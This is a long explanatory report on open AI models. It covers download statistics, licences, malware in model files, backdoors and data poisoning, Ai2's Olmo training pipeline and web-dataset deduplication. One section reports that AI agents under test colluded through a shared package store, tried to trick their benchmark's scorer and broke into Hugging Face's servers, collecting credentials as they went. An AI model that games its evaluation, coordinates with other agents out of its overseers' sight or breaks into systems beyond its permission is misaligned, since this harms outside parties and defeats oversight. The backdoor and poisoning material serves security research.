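The news report's figures imply about 6.1 billion downloads, far more than the study's total for five years. They probably come from the project's online dashboard, which uses public counts that include repeat downloads. The totals may also differ because downloads of a volunteer's conversion of Qwen are sometimes counted under Alibaba and sometimes under the volunteer. China leads the United States by only 1.3 percentage points in the study, but other evidence supports that lead. Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and also found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025, after which the gap widened.

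### What a download count leaves out

Software accounts for many downloads. The inference program vLLM, for example, automatically fetches a small, old Meta model whenever its developers test new code. Longpre and colleagues tried to correct for this by counting downloads only in the first year after a model's creation. Old models dominate uncorrected counts. The AI Wire reports that all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model for comparing the meaning of texts, had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, though only 5,156 users had "liked" it. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded. Thirteen had dates in 2022, but some of those may be older, because the Hub gives every model from before March 2022 that month's date.

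Downloads understate how much the largest models are used, because a hosting company can download Kimi K3 once and serve it to thousands of customers. Models with more than 100 billion parameters account for only 1% of all-time downloads, but that share is a poor indicator of how much text they produce. Download counts also don't show what people did with a model or whether they ran it.

Even the basic totals are hard to compare. Longpre and colleagues found 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads in August 2025. A year later, theCUBE Research reported that 85.6% of models had fewer than 200, which leaves about 426,000 with 200 or more. A model's lifetime downloads cannot fall, so unless users deleted hundreds of thousands of models, the two figures must come from different counting methods.

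### Missing cards and lost licence terms

Laufer and colleagues collected data on 1.86 million models on the Hub and found model cards for 67% of them, with a median length of about 238 words. Models in family trees almost always have a card, but a derivative's card is on average about half as long as its parent's. About 30% of derivatives' cards contain a phrase indicating that software generated the text. A user of a fourth-generation model may learn little from its card about how its maker changed it or what the original developer warned against.

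Licence labels can also change between a model and its derivatives. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and child models and found different licences in 15% of them. Most of the changes were from restrictive to permissive terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, requires anyone who shares a derivative to pass on the agreement and its use restrictions. When the label on a Gemma derivative changed, it most often became Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which has such a condition.

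A relabelled derivative is still subject to the original terms, so a company that checks only the label may break a licence it has never seen. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers' preference for openness outweighs their fear of enforcement. Carelessness could also explain the pattern, since uploaders may copy a template or choose a familiar licence without reading the parent model's. Labels alone are not enough to tell these explanations apart or to identify which changes the original developer permitted.

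Popular models also come with less information than they used to. In the sample that Longpre and colleagues annotated, models with disclosed and available training data accounted for 79% of downloads up to 2022, but only 40% in 2025. The share for models with no documented licence rose from 17% to 31%.

### What Hugging Face removes

Hugging Face's content policy forbids illegal material, harassment, malware, sexual content involving children and sexual content made without the consent of the person it shows. When users report a repository, staff may ask the uploader for better documentation, label the repository as not suitable for every audience, require gated access, disable access or delete it. Staff leave up thousands of model variants whose makers have removed the original model's refusals.

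In June 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher uploaded GPT-4chan to the Hub. He had fine-tuned the language model on posts from a message board known for racism. Hugging Face first restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads, but copies remained available on other websites.

Deleting a repository doesn't remove the copies people have already saved, and anyone with a copy can upload it again under another name. A filter that recognises the original files would miss a quantised or merged version because its weights are different. The AI company Runway deleted its repository for the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in August 2024, and other users posted copies. Longpre and colleagues found that one copy was the second most downloaded new model on the Hub over the following year, and another was fifth. Removal can still help, as Casper and colleagues note that withdrawing a model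 from a service can make it much less accessible.

### Files that can run code

Downloading a model can be as risky as downloading a program. For years, most developers saved weights in pickle, Python's general-purpose format for saving data. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved data, and a malicious one can include instructions that steal passwords or install other software when a user loads the file.

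Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file lists the name and size of each table of weights, followed by the numbers themselves, and contains no instructions to run. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the format in 2023 and found no flaw that would let a file execute code. Most major developers now use it, but the Hub still accepts pickle files, and old models often exist only in that format.

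Hugging Face scans uploads for malware with its own tools and those of security companies, and displays warnings. By April 2025 one of these companies, Protect AI, had flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. Many warnings are false alarms, which teach users to ignore the warnings. Scanners also miss real attacks. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs found two malicious models that Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged, and JFrog, another security firm, reported 25 that earlier scans had missed.

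A safe file format does not help if a user runs other code from the same repository. In May 2026, a repository posing as an OpenAI privacy tool reached first place on the Hub's trending list and infected users with credential-stealing malware. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) cites an estimate by the security firm HiddenLayer that about 244,000 users downloaded and ran it in roughly 36 hours. If that number comes from the download counter, it probably overstates the number of victims, because the counter tracks downloads rather than how many people ran the file.

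### Backdoors and poisoned data

Weights can be dangerous even if the file that holds them is safe. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because the testers do not know the trigger. Malware scanners cannot find the backdoor because it consists of the same kind of numbers as the rest of the model.

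An attacker can alter a model and upload it under a name that resembles a trusted one. In 2023 the security company Mithril Security changed an EleutherAI model so that it gave a false answer about the first Moon landing, then uploaded it under a misspelling of EleutherAI's name. The altered model scored almost the same as the original on a standard test. Fine-tuning a suspect model may not make it safe. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, showed that some backdoors survived the usual safety training. Casper and colleagues argue that open-weight models are particularly exposed because many people modify them in turn. Any of these people could add a backdoor, and it may be hard to find out who did.

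Attackers can also poison training data by placing documents where developers are likely to collect them. Researchers had often assumed that an attacker needed to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text, and added 100, 250 or 500 documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

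Attacks using 250 poisoned documents worked at every model size tested, while attacks using 100 did not work reliably. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. That model was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not protect it.

The experiment suggests that a developer cannot assume a huge dataset will dilute a few hundred bad documents. The Hub's million datasets give attackers many places to put such documents, though attackers must still get them past a developer's filters. The experiment does not show that 250 documents could make a model write insecure code or ignore its safety training. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to teach and measure, and the best open models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Publishing training data lets outsiders search for bad documents,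 though they may not know what to look for.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI was running the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which agents must find and exploit software flaws, and had meant to keep them isolated from one another.

Two METR researchers and a colleague from the non-profit Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents began communicating through an internal store of software packages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them. On 11 July they turned to attacking Hugging Face,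 and about 700 agents joined in.

The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a malicious dataset caused one of the company's servers to run the agents' code. They then collected credentials and moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. When Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, it did not know which model was used in the attack or whether the agents had reached customer data.

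The company later published a detailed timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*. It reconstructs about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or a similar benchmark, and read some search records. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered public models, datasets or Spaces, and its published software packages were clean. The damage could have spread much further if the agents had changed a popular model or the transformers library, since users would have downloaded the altered version from its official source.

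Hugging Face believed the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions. METR's investigation, by Wijk and colleagues, found that the agents were mainly looking for clues about how the scorer worked. They had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR had better evidence of motive because it could read the agents' reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts, while Hugging Face had to infer motive from the agents' actions. But METR relied heavily on AI tools to analyse the transcripts, and these tools often made mistakes. Its data also missed a small part of the activity.

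OpenAI disclosed its role later in July. It said its own security team had noticed the unusual activity, and that Hugging Face had already stopped the attack when the two companies made contact. Hugging Face fixed the flaws in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the exposed credentials. It also tightened controls on what its servers may run and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day of the week. It reported the break-in to the police and advised users to replace their access tokens, the keys that let programs use their accounts.

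Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with closed models, but their providers' safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack code. It instead ran Zhipu's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials to an outside provider. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before they need it, though it says this is not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

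Schneier, a security researcher, asked why prosecutors had not charged OpenAI under the main US computer-crime law. He compared the break-in to the Morris worm of 1988, an experimental program that spread beyond its author's control and disabled thousands of computers.

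## How Ai2 builds fully open models

Most models on the Hub come as finished weights, with little record of how they were made. The non-profit Ai2 also publishes the data, code and checkpoints behind its language models. Its main family, Olmo 3, performed nearly as well as the best open-weight models of the same size when it was released in late 2025. Training the largest version cost about $2.75 million in computing time. Many of the people who built Olmo 3 have since left for Microsoft, but Ai2 is now pretraining a successor.

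### Ai2 and its funders

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen started Ai2 in 2014, and it had about 200 staff in March 2026. Allen's company Vulcan funded the institute at first, and his estate funded it later, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*. Ai2's main backer today is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that Allen left instructions to set up.

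In 2025 Ai2 also won backing from the US National Science Foundation and NVIDIA for a five-year, $152 million project to build open models for scientific research. The project is called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science (OMAI). Its computing cluster began running in spring 2026.

After the first Olmo, Ai2 released Olmo 2, whose models have up to 32 billion parameters and were trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes them as competitive with Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models of similar size.

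### Training the base model

Olmo 3 comes in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 trained both in six stages. The first three produce a base model, and the last three are post-training. The paper *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes each stage in detail.

Ai2 pretrained the models on Dolma 3, a mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific PDFs, code and other text. It trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the whole mix once and stopped the larger one at 5.5 trillion tokens. Ai2 published the exact mix, the pool of 9 trillion tokens it came from and a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power. It also published checkpoints from pretraining and every later stage.

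Mid-training used only 100 billion tokens, less than 2% as many as pretraining, but it had a large effect. Ai2 chose high-quality text for this stage, with a lot of mathematics, code, questions and answers, and worked reasoning, some of it written by OpenAI's closed models GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. The larger model's score rose from 48.4 to 69.7 on Ai2's own set of maths tests, and from 29.8 to 39.7 on code. Some of that gain came from merging two mid-training runs, which used different random seeds, by averaging their weights. Separately, the runs scored 66.8 and 65.4 on maths.

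Ai2 tried five candidate mixes for mid-training and published the results. A mix that dropped general questions in favour of maths, code and reasoning scored 3.5 points higher on maths than the final mix, but almost 8 points lower on multiple-choice questions outside science. In a smaller experiment, Ai2 added the special markers that separate turns in a chat, and the model began to write those markers in its answers. Its score on a test of school maths fell from 49 to 0, mostly because the scoring program could no longer read the answers.

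The third stage, long-context extension, increased the amount of text the models can handle at once from 8,192 tokens to 65,536. The smaller model trained on 50 billion tokens and the larger one on 100 billion. About a third of this data came from long documents, mostly scientific PDFs, and the rest from the mid-training mix. When Ai2 reversed those proportions, the model lost 2.5 points on ordinary short tasks instead of 0.8. Ai2 also inserted artificial exercises into some documents, such as counting how often a word appeared.

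At the full 65,000 tokens, the larger model scored 79.7 on RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts. That was close to Qwen 2.5 32B (80.7) but well below Mistral Small 3.1 (88.8). The stage also lowered the larger model's maths score by about 8 points. Ai2 released the long documents as a pool of about 640 billion tokens.

### Post-training and Tülu 3

Ai2 post-trains its models following Tülu 3, a method it published in 2024 and first applied to Meta's Llama 3.1. Developers can use the method on any open-weight model, because it needs the weights but not the original training data. The Letter Two's *Ai2 Unveils the Tiniest OLMo 2 Model* (2025) lists three steps: distillation from strong models, preference tuning that uses the model's own answers, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Ai2 releases intermediate versions of the model after individual steps, as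 well as the final version. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) uses the intermediate versions from Tülu 3, Olmo 2 and Olmo 3.

Olmo 3 has an Instruct version, which answers directly, and a Think version, which writes out its reasoning first. To make the Think version, Ai2 began with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The dataset has about 2.25 million prompts for maths, code, science, chat and safety, including some from Ai2's WildGuard project. DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B wrote much of the reasoning in the answers. Ai2 discarded answers that were incomplete or incorrect, contained too many Chinese characters, or showed signs of Chinese political values.

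This use of other models limits how far anyone can trace Olmo 3's behaviour, even though Ai2 published the examples. A researcher may find the QwQ-32B answer that led to a habit in Olmo 3, but cannot trace that answer back to QwQ-32B's own training data, because Alibaba has not released it.

The next stage, direct preference optimisation (DPO), uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better than the other. For each answer, let r be the logarithm of its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the model at the start of the stage. In its standard form, DPO minimises

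−log σ(β(r_better − r_worse)),

where σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its starting point. The quantity falls when the better answer gains probability relative to the worse one.

Ai2 found an unusual use for this method. Training Olmo 3 further to imitate answers from Qwen3 32B made it worse, which suggested that it had little left to learn by copying. Ai2 then paired the same answers with much poorer ones, and training on the contrast improved the model. Ettinger and colleagues call this delta learning, because the difference between the two answers matters more than the quality of either.

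In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as by comparing a maths answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Ai2's method builds on an algorithm called GRPO, which samples several answers to one problem and compares each reward with the group's average. If two of eight attempts are right and a right answer earns 1 point, the average is 0.25. Training makes the two right answers more probable and the six wrong ones less so. Ai2 also trained Olmo 3 on general chat, where another language model graded the answers because no program could verify them.

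Ai2 first released the larger Think model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning. It then trained the model for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, reached 2,300 steps and released the result as Olmo 3.1 on 12 December 2025. The table gives scores for the 32-billion-parameter Think model after each stage, with Qwen 3 for comparison.

| Test | SFT | DPO | Olmo 3 (RLVR) | Olmo 3.1 (longer RLVR) | Qwen 3 32B |
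|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 | 70.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 | 90.2 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 | 37.3 |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 55.7 | 57.6 | 58.1 | 56.7 | 67.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 88.8 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 | 75.6 |

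The extra reinforcement learning helped most with following precise instructions and competition maths. It barely changed general knowledge, and the chat score fell by 5 points. Ai2 stopped because it ran out of computing time, although scores were still rising.

Ai2 also released RL-Zero, a set of models that skip the first two stages of post-training and go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. Most earlier experiments of this kind used open-weight models with secret training data. In some of them, meaningless rewards oddly raised test scores as much as correct ones did, possibly because the models had already seen the test questions. Researchers can check Olmo 3's training data for test questions, and Ai2 removed overlaps between the RL-Zero problems and the earlier training data.

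### Cost and results

Training the first 32-billion-parameter Think model took 56 days on 1,024 NVIDIA H100 chips. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that this cost $2.75 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour. The first three stages took about 47 days and post-training took nine. At the same hourly rate, the additional training for Olmo 3.1 would cost about $226,000.

Developing a model like this would cost more than the estimate, which leaves out all salaries and the experiments Ai2 ran before the 56 days began, when it worked out its methods on models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. While Ai2 was developing the post-training method, evaluations alone used 10% to 20% of its computing budget.

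Olmo 3.1 beat Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on competition maths and following precise instructions, but trailed it on programming, science, general knowledge and chat. Ai2 stresses that Olmo 3 trained on about one sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3. That comparison somewhat overstates Olmo 3's efficiency, because Olmo 3 learned from answers generated by Alibaba's models and so benefited from their training.

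Another concern is that Ai2 might have tuned Olmo 3 to its own tests. Ai2 held back four tests of the base model until after release. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 3.5 to 18.5 points below Qwen 2.5 32B on all four but roughly matched Google's Gemma 3 27B. Olmo 3's code and science results on the main tests were also closer to Gemma's than to Qwen's, so the held-back tests give little reason to suspect heavy tuning.

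### Olmo Hybrid

In March 2026 Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that combines attention layers with recurrent layers. Olmo 3, by contrast, is a transformer, like most language models. Its attention layers compare each new token with earlier ones, which is good for recalling exact details but needs a cache that grows with the text. A recurrent layer instead keeps a fixed-size summary and updates it after every token, which takes less memory but can lose details. According to Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026), developers had not agreed on whether the benefits of hybrids justified the cost of building large ones.

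Olmo Hybrid reached the same MMLU score as Olmo 3 7B with 49% fewer training tokens. It also trained as quickly per token, and after mid-training it did better in all of Ai2's main test areas. Ai2 (2026) attributes the efficiency gain to the architecture, but Olmo Hybrid was also trained on an improved data mix, which could explain part of the difference.

Because Ai2 published checkpoints for both models, outsiders can compare them throughout training. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) matched 30 pairs of checkpoints from the same training steps and measured how well each model predicted text in six fields. One comparison used only selected tokens and excluded those the models could copy from earlier in the text, which shifted the results in the hybrid's favour at all 30 points. These results are not independent, because each checkpoint came from further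 training of the one before.

### Checkpoints, Pythia and Olmicro

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tests Olmo 2 checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training and post-training to find when biases appear, which a finished model's weights alone cannot show. It also found that, for the 1-billion-parameter model, the weights on the main download page differed from the checkpoint that Ai2's documentation identified as final. A researcher who assumed they were the same could mistake the difference for an effect of post-training.

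Studies of checkpoints can require little computing power. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) examined 37 checkpoints from the first 76 billion tokens of Olmo 2 1B's training and up to 20 from Olmo 3 7B. The main experiments took about six hours on an Apple computer's graphics processor.

For several years the standard tool for such work was EleutherAI's Pythia, released in 2023. It is a set of eight models, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same data in the same order. Researchers used it to study how models memorise text and gain new abilities. Pythia is now badly out of date. Its largest model does no better than guessing on the MMLU benchmark and can handle only 2,048 tokens.

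Ai2 designed Olmicro, released on 30 November 2026, to do the same job with newer methods. Olmicro's five base models went through the same three stages as the Olmo 3 base model, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. Ai2 published 1,707 checkpoints, along with the training data, code and evaluation results.

| | Pythia | Olmicro |
|---|---|---|
| Sizes | Eight, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters | Five, from 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters |
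| Training text | About 300 billion tokens for every size | 623 billion to 5.27 trillion tokens, more for larger models |
| Architecture | Transformer | Hybrid: 80% recurrent layers, 20% attention layers |
| Longest text | 2,048 tokens | About 64,000 tokens |
| First checkpoints after the start | Steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on | Step 1,000 |

Olmicro's recurrent layers are a type called Gated DeltaNet. Each one stores associations in a fixed-size table. For every new token, it fades the old contents and replaces what it had stored under a similar key. Because only a fifth of its layers use attention, an Olmicro model needs about a fifth of the cache it would need if all of them did.

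The largest Olmicro averages 56.5 on Ai2's tests. Hugging Face's SmolLM3, which is slightly larger, averages 56.7 but was trained on more than twice as many tokens. Among the models for which Ai2 could estimate the computing power used, only Falcon-H1 scored higher with a similar amount. Scores also rise predictably with size. A line fitted to the four smaller models predicted the largest model's score to within 0.3 points, so a laboratory might test an idea on a small model before paying to train a bigger one. However, this is only one prediction, and it covers only the step from 1.4 to 2.7 billion parameters.

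Training the smallest Olmicro model takes about a day on one server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, so a university could repeat the whole run. The largest takes about a week on 16 such servers.

Pythia remains the better choice for some experiments. Its models differ only in size, whereas Olmicro's largest model had twelve times as much pretraining text as its smallest, so a difference between those two could come from size or data. Pythia also has checkpoints from the first few training steps, which *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses to follow early language learning. Olmicro's checkpoints miss that period because they are 1,000 steps apart, or 5,000 for some models in the last stage. Olmicro's largest model is also less than a quarter the size of Pythia's, and findings about its recurrent layers may not apply to ordinary transformers.

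Ai2 released three other projects in the same week:

- DR Tulu 2 is a research agent with 4 billion parameters that searches for sources and writes answers. Ai2 trained it on a stored collection of web pages, which cut search fees in its experiments from $4,548 to $17.52, according to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*.
- MolmoWeb 2 is a family of agents that operate websites, with up to 27 billion parameters. Ai2 published the weights and training data, as Wiggers (2026), in *Introducing MolmoWeb 2*, explains.
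- Molmo 3 interprets images and video, and can reason about the position of objects in three dimensions.

### Other fully open projects

Several other groups publish their data and code as well as their weights. Stanford University leads one such project, Marin. Swiss universities built Apertus with the country's national supercomputing centre and trained it on text in more than 1,000 languages. LLM360, a project with roots in Abu Dhabi, makes K2-V2, which is unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Ettinger and colleagues tested the base models from all three alongside Olmo 3.

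| Base model | Training tokens | Maths | Code | Science questions | Reading and general questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | About 6 trillion | 61.9 | 39.7 | 74.5 | 79.8 |
| Marin 32B | 6.5 trillion | 49.3 | 30.8 | 75.9 | 80.3 |
| Apertus 70B | 15 trillion | 39.7 | 23.3 | 70.0 | 75.0 |
| K2-V2 70B | 15 trillion | 72.9 | 38.4 | 75.7 | 75.6 |

Olmo 3 clearly beats Marin on maths and code, and the two are about level on the other tests. K2-V2 scores 11 points higher than Olmo 3 on maths, but it is more than twice the size, and this score comes from a version uploaded two months after Olmo 3's release. Apertus has the lowest scores, but the tests are mostly in English and barely measure its ability in other languages. Ai2 also used these tests to guide Olmo 3's development, which may give Olmo 3 an advantage.

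Ettinger and colleagues list NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano as open-weight, not fully open. NVIDIA withholds some of the training data, which matters most when someone wants to prove that a document was absent from it. Searching the published data can't prove this, because the document may be in the part NVIDIA kept back. Olmo 3's data can be searched to settle the question, at least for the text Ai2 used directly. Partial releases are still useful to other developers, and Ai2 used more than 100,000 programming examples from Nemotron's data to train Olmo 3.

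Full release also lets others repeat the training. In October 2026 Ai2 reported that Google had recreated the Olmo 3 7B training run with different software and on its own type of chip. Nobody outside NVIDIA could do this for a Nemotron model without finding substitutes for the missing data.

### Can Ai2 keep doing this?

Ai2 can afford the computing for a model like Olmo 3. OMAI's $152 million comes to about $30 million a year, enough to pay for the final training run eleven times over, though the money must also cover equipment and research. Matching the largest models would cost far more. Kimi K3 has almost 90 times as many parameters as Olmo 3.1, and the leading companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Wolfe accepts in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* that Olmo 3 trails the best models, but argues that its value lies in its transparency. An older model may be good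 enough for studying how training works, but small models may lack the abilities that worry safety researchers most.

Ai2's leaders have said they cannot keep up at the largest scale. When chief executive Ali Farhadi resigned in March 2026, board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether such work was the best use of donations. Farhadi soon joined Microsoft, as did Hanna Hajishirzi, who had helped lead the Olmo project.

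By May at least ten former Ai2 employees had moved to Microsoft, including what GeekWire called the core of the Olmo team. Six of them are among the 30 core contributors named in the Olmo 3 report. Publishing the code and data partly protects Ai2, since new staff can study how their predecessors built the model, but the departing researchers also knew which experiments to try next.

Funding may have contributed to the departures. People familiar with the matter told GeekWire that the Fund for Science and Technology was replacing its general annual grant with funding for individual proposals. They expected the fund to favour practical uses of AI over new foundation models. The fund said Ai2's work and mission remained the same and that the fund was still developing its strategy. Ai2's programmes for 2026 were already fully funded.

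In June 2026 it was still unclear whether Ai2 would keep pretraining Olmo models from scratch. Hilf had promised in March that work on Olmo would continue, and a spokesperson later said Ai2 remained committed to "a fully open AI ecosystem". Neither statement ruled out building on another developer's weights. Ai2 was more definite in October, when it announced that the next Olmo was "now in pre-training". The new model is both a hybrid and a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the model's weights for each token. Ai2 had already published Olmo-core 3, the software for training large models of this kind.

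Olmicro is further evidence that Ai2 can still pretrain models, but the largest Olmicro model has less than a tenth of the parameters of Olmo 3 32B. The next Olmo will be a better test of what the remaining team can do. Later Olmo models will need funding too, and some of Ai2's new money is for other work. *Ai2 gets $5M from Google* (Bishop, 2026) reported that in November Google gave Ai2 about $5 million and $1.8 million in cloud credits to develop a climate model.

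## How open datasets are built, and what limits them

Most open training datasets start from Common Crawl, a non-profit's archive of web pages. Dataset builders extract the text, discard most of it and choose how much of the rest to use. For Dolma 3, Ai2 discarded about 96% of the web pages before choosing from the remainder. Once a dataset is public, anyone can check or reuse these decisions. But the publisher rarely owns the text and cannot recall copies if someone finds private or illegal material in them.

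### From web pages to text

Common Crawl has collected web pages since 2007 and publishes them in snapshots. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues, 2024) describes how Hugging Face turned 96 snapshots into FineWeb, an English dataset of 15 trillion tokens. To choose most of the processing steps, the team trained two models with 1.7 billion parameters for each option, using different random samples of the data, and averaged their scores on eight tests. Training more than 70 models took about 80,000 hours on H100 chips, which would cost $160,000 at $2 an hour.

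Builders first separate each page's text from its menus and code. Common Crawl supplies a text version of every page, but that version still contains a lot of menu text. Models performed better when trained on text that Hugging Face extracted from the raw pages. A small classifier then predicts each page's language, and FineWeb keeps pages rated at least 65% likely to be English.

Simple rules remove adult sites, spam, gibberish and pages that repeat themselves. Stricter rules can improve a model but also discard good text. One rule from C4, an older Google dataset, deletes every line that does not end in punctuation. It improved results on a test of common sense more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other C4 rules together worked better than this one and removed only 7%, so Hugging Face used those.

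The table shows how much was left after each stage. The figures for Dolma 3 come from Ettinger and colleagues and cover only its web pages.

| Stage | FineWeb | Dolma 3 web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Source | 96 snapshots | 104 snapshots, 252.6 billion pages |
| After language and basic quality filters | 36 trillion tokens | 38.8 billion pages |
| After removing duplicates | 20 trillion tokens | 9.7 billion pages |
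| Final dataset | 15 trillion tokens | 4.5 trillion tokens, from 3.15 billion pages |

### Finding duplicates

Common Crawl contains duplicate text because it visits many pages repeatedly and websites copy each other. A model trained on the same text many times learns less per token and is more likely to memorise it. Exact copies are easy to find by computing a hash, a short number derived from a page's text, because identical pages have identical hashes. Removing exact copies alone cut the number of Ai2's filtered pages by 67%.

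Near-copies, such as one news story under two different headers, have different hashes. Comparing every pair of pages is impractical, because the 12.8 billion pages Ai2 had left form about 80 billion billion pairs. Both projects instead use MinHash, a method that estimates similarity from a few numbers per page. FineWeb's version works as follows:

1. List every run of five consecutive words on each page. The similarity s of two pages is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs on the two pages together.
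2. Turn each run into a number with a hash function and keep only the smallest number. Every run is equally likely to produce the smallest number, so two pages get the same one with probability s.
3. Repeat this with 112 hash functions and divide the results into 14 bands of eight.
4. Treat two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers match in at least one band.

All the numbers in a band of r hashes match with probability s^r. The chance that none of b bands matches is (1 − s^r)^b, so the method detects a pair with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b. For s = 0.75, r = 8 and b = 14, s^r is about 0.100. The chance that no band matches is 0.900^14, or about 0.23, so the method detects 77% of such pairs.

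More hashes give a sharper cut-off. RefinedWeb, the dataset behind the Falcon models, used 450 bands of 20 hashes each, about 80 times FineWeb's total. The table applies the formula to both.

| Similarity of two pages | Detected by FineWeb's settings | Detected by RefinedWeb's settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 21% | 2% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
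| 0.85 | 98.8% | Over 99.9% |

If deduplication misses a pair of duplicates, a redundant page stays in the dataset, which usually does little harm. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit of deduplication comes from removing groups of hundreds of thousands of copies, and each page in such a group has many chances to match another.

A false match can be worse than a missed one because it deletes text that may exist nowhere else. Two court rulings with a similarity of 0.6 have a 21% chance of matching under FineWeb's settings. FineWeb also groups matches, so if pages A and B both match page C, it keeps only one of the three, even if A and B are quite different. For web pages, Ai2 calculates the actual similarity of the pages within each group, which catches false matches but cannot find missed ones. It skipped this check for its scientific PDFs.

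### When removing duplicates backfires

Hugging Face expected the best results from removing duplicates across all 96 snapshots. It worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, deleting from each anything that a newer one contained. This removed up to 90% of the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens, but models trained on them were barely better than models trained with all the duplicates.

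To find out why, the team trained two models on text from a single 2013 snapshot. The model trained on text that the process had deleted was better than the one trained on the 31 billion tokens that had survived. Good pages often stay online for years and reappear in later snapshots, whereas much of the text unique to 2013 was advertisements and lists of keywords.

Penedo and colleagues therefore removed duplicates within each snapshot separately, so a page that appears in every snapshot can occur in FineWeb 96 times. They also compared the poor text left over from 2013 with better text on more than 50 measures to design three new filters, which removed 22% of tokens and raised the average score by about 1%.

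Ai2 removes duplicates across all snapshots anyway, and later repeats the pages it rates highest. The two results are compatible because removing duplicates everywhere raises the proportion of junk, which does less damage if a later step removes it.

### Scoring and mixing

Rules can filter out broken pages but not dull ones, so builders also train classifiers to score quality. To build FineWeb-Edu, Hugging Face had Llama 3 70B rate the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. It then trained a classifier that needs much less compute to imitate those ratings, and kept the FineWeb pages that scored at least 3. That left 1.3 trillion tokens, less than a tenth of FineWeb.

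With equal amounts of training, models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on the MMLU knowledge test, compared with 33% for those trained on FineWeb. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the scores were 57% and 46%. FineWeb-Edu's filter also favours text about education and history over text about business, entertainment and travel. Developers can use similar classifiers to remove dangerous technical knowledge from training data.

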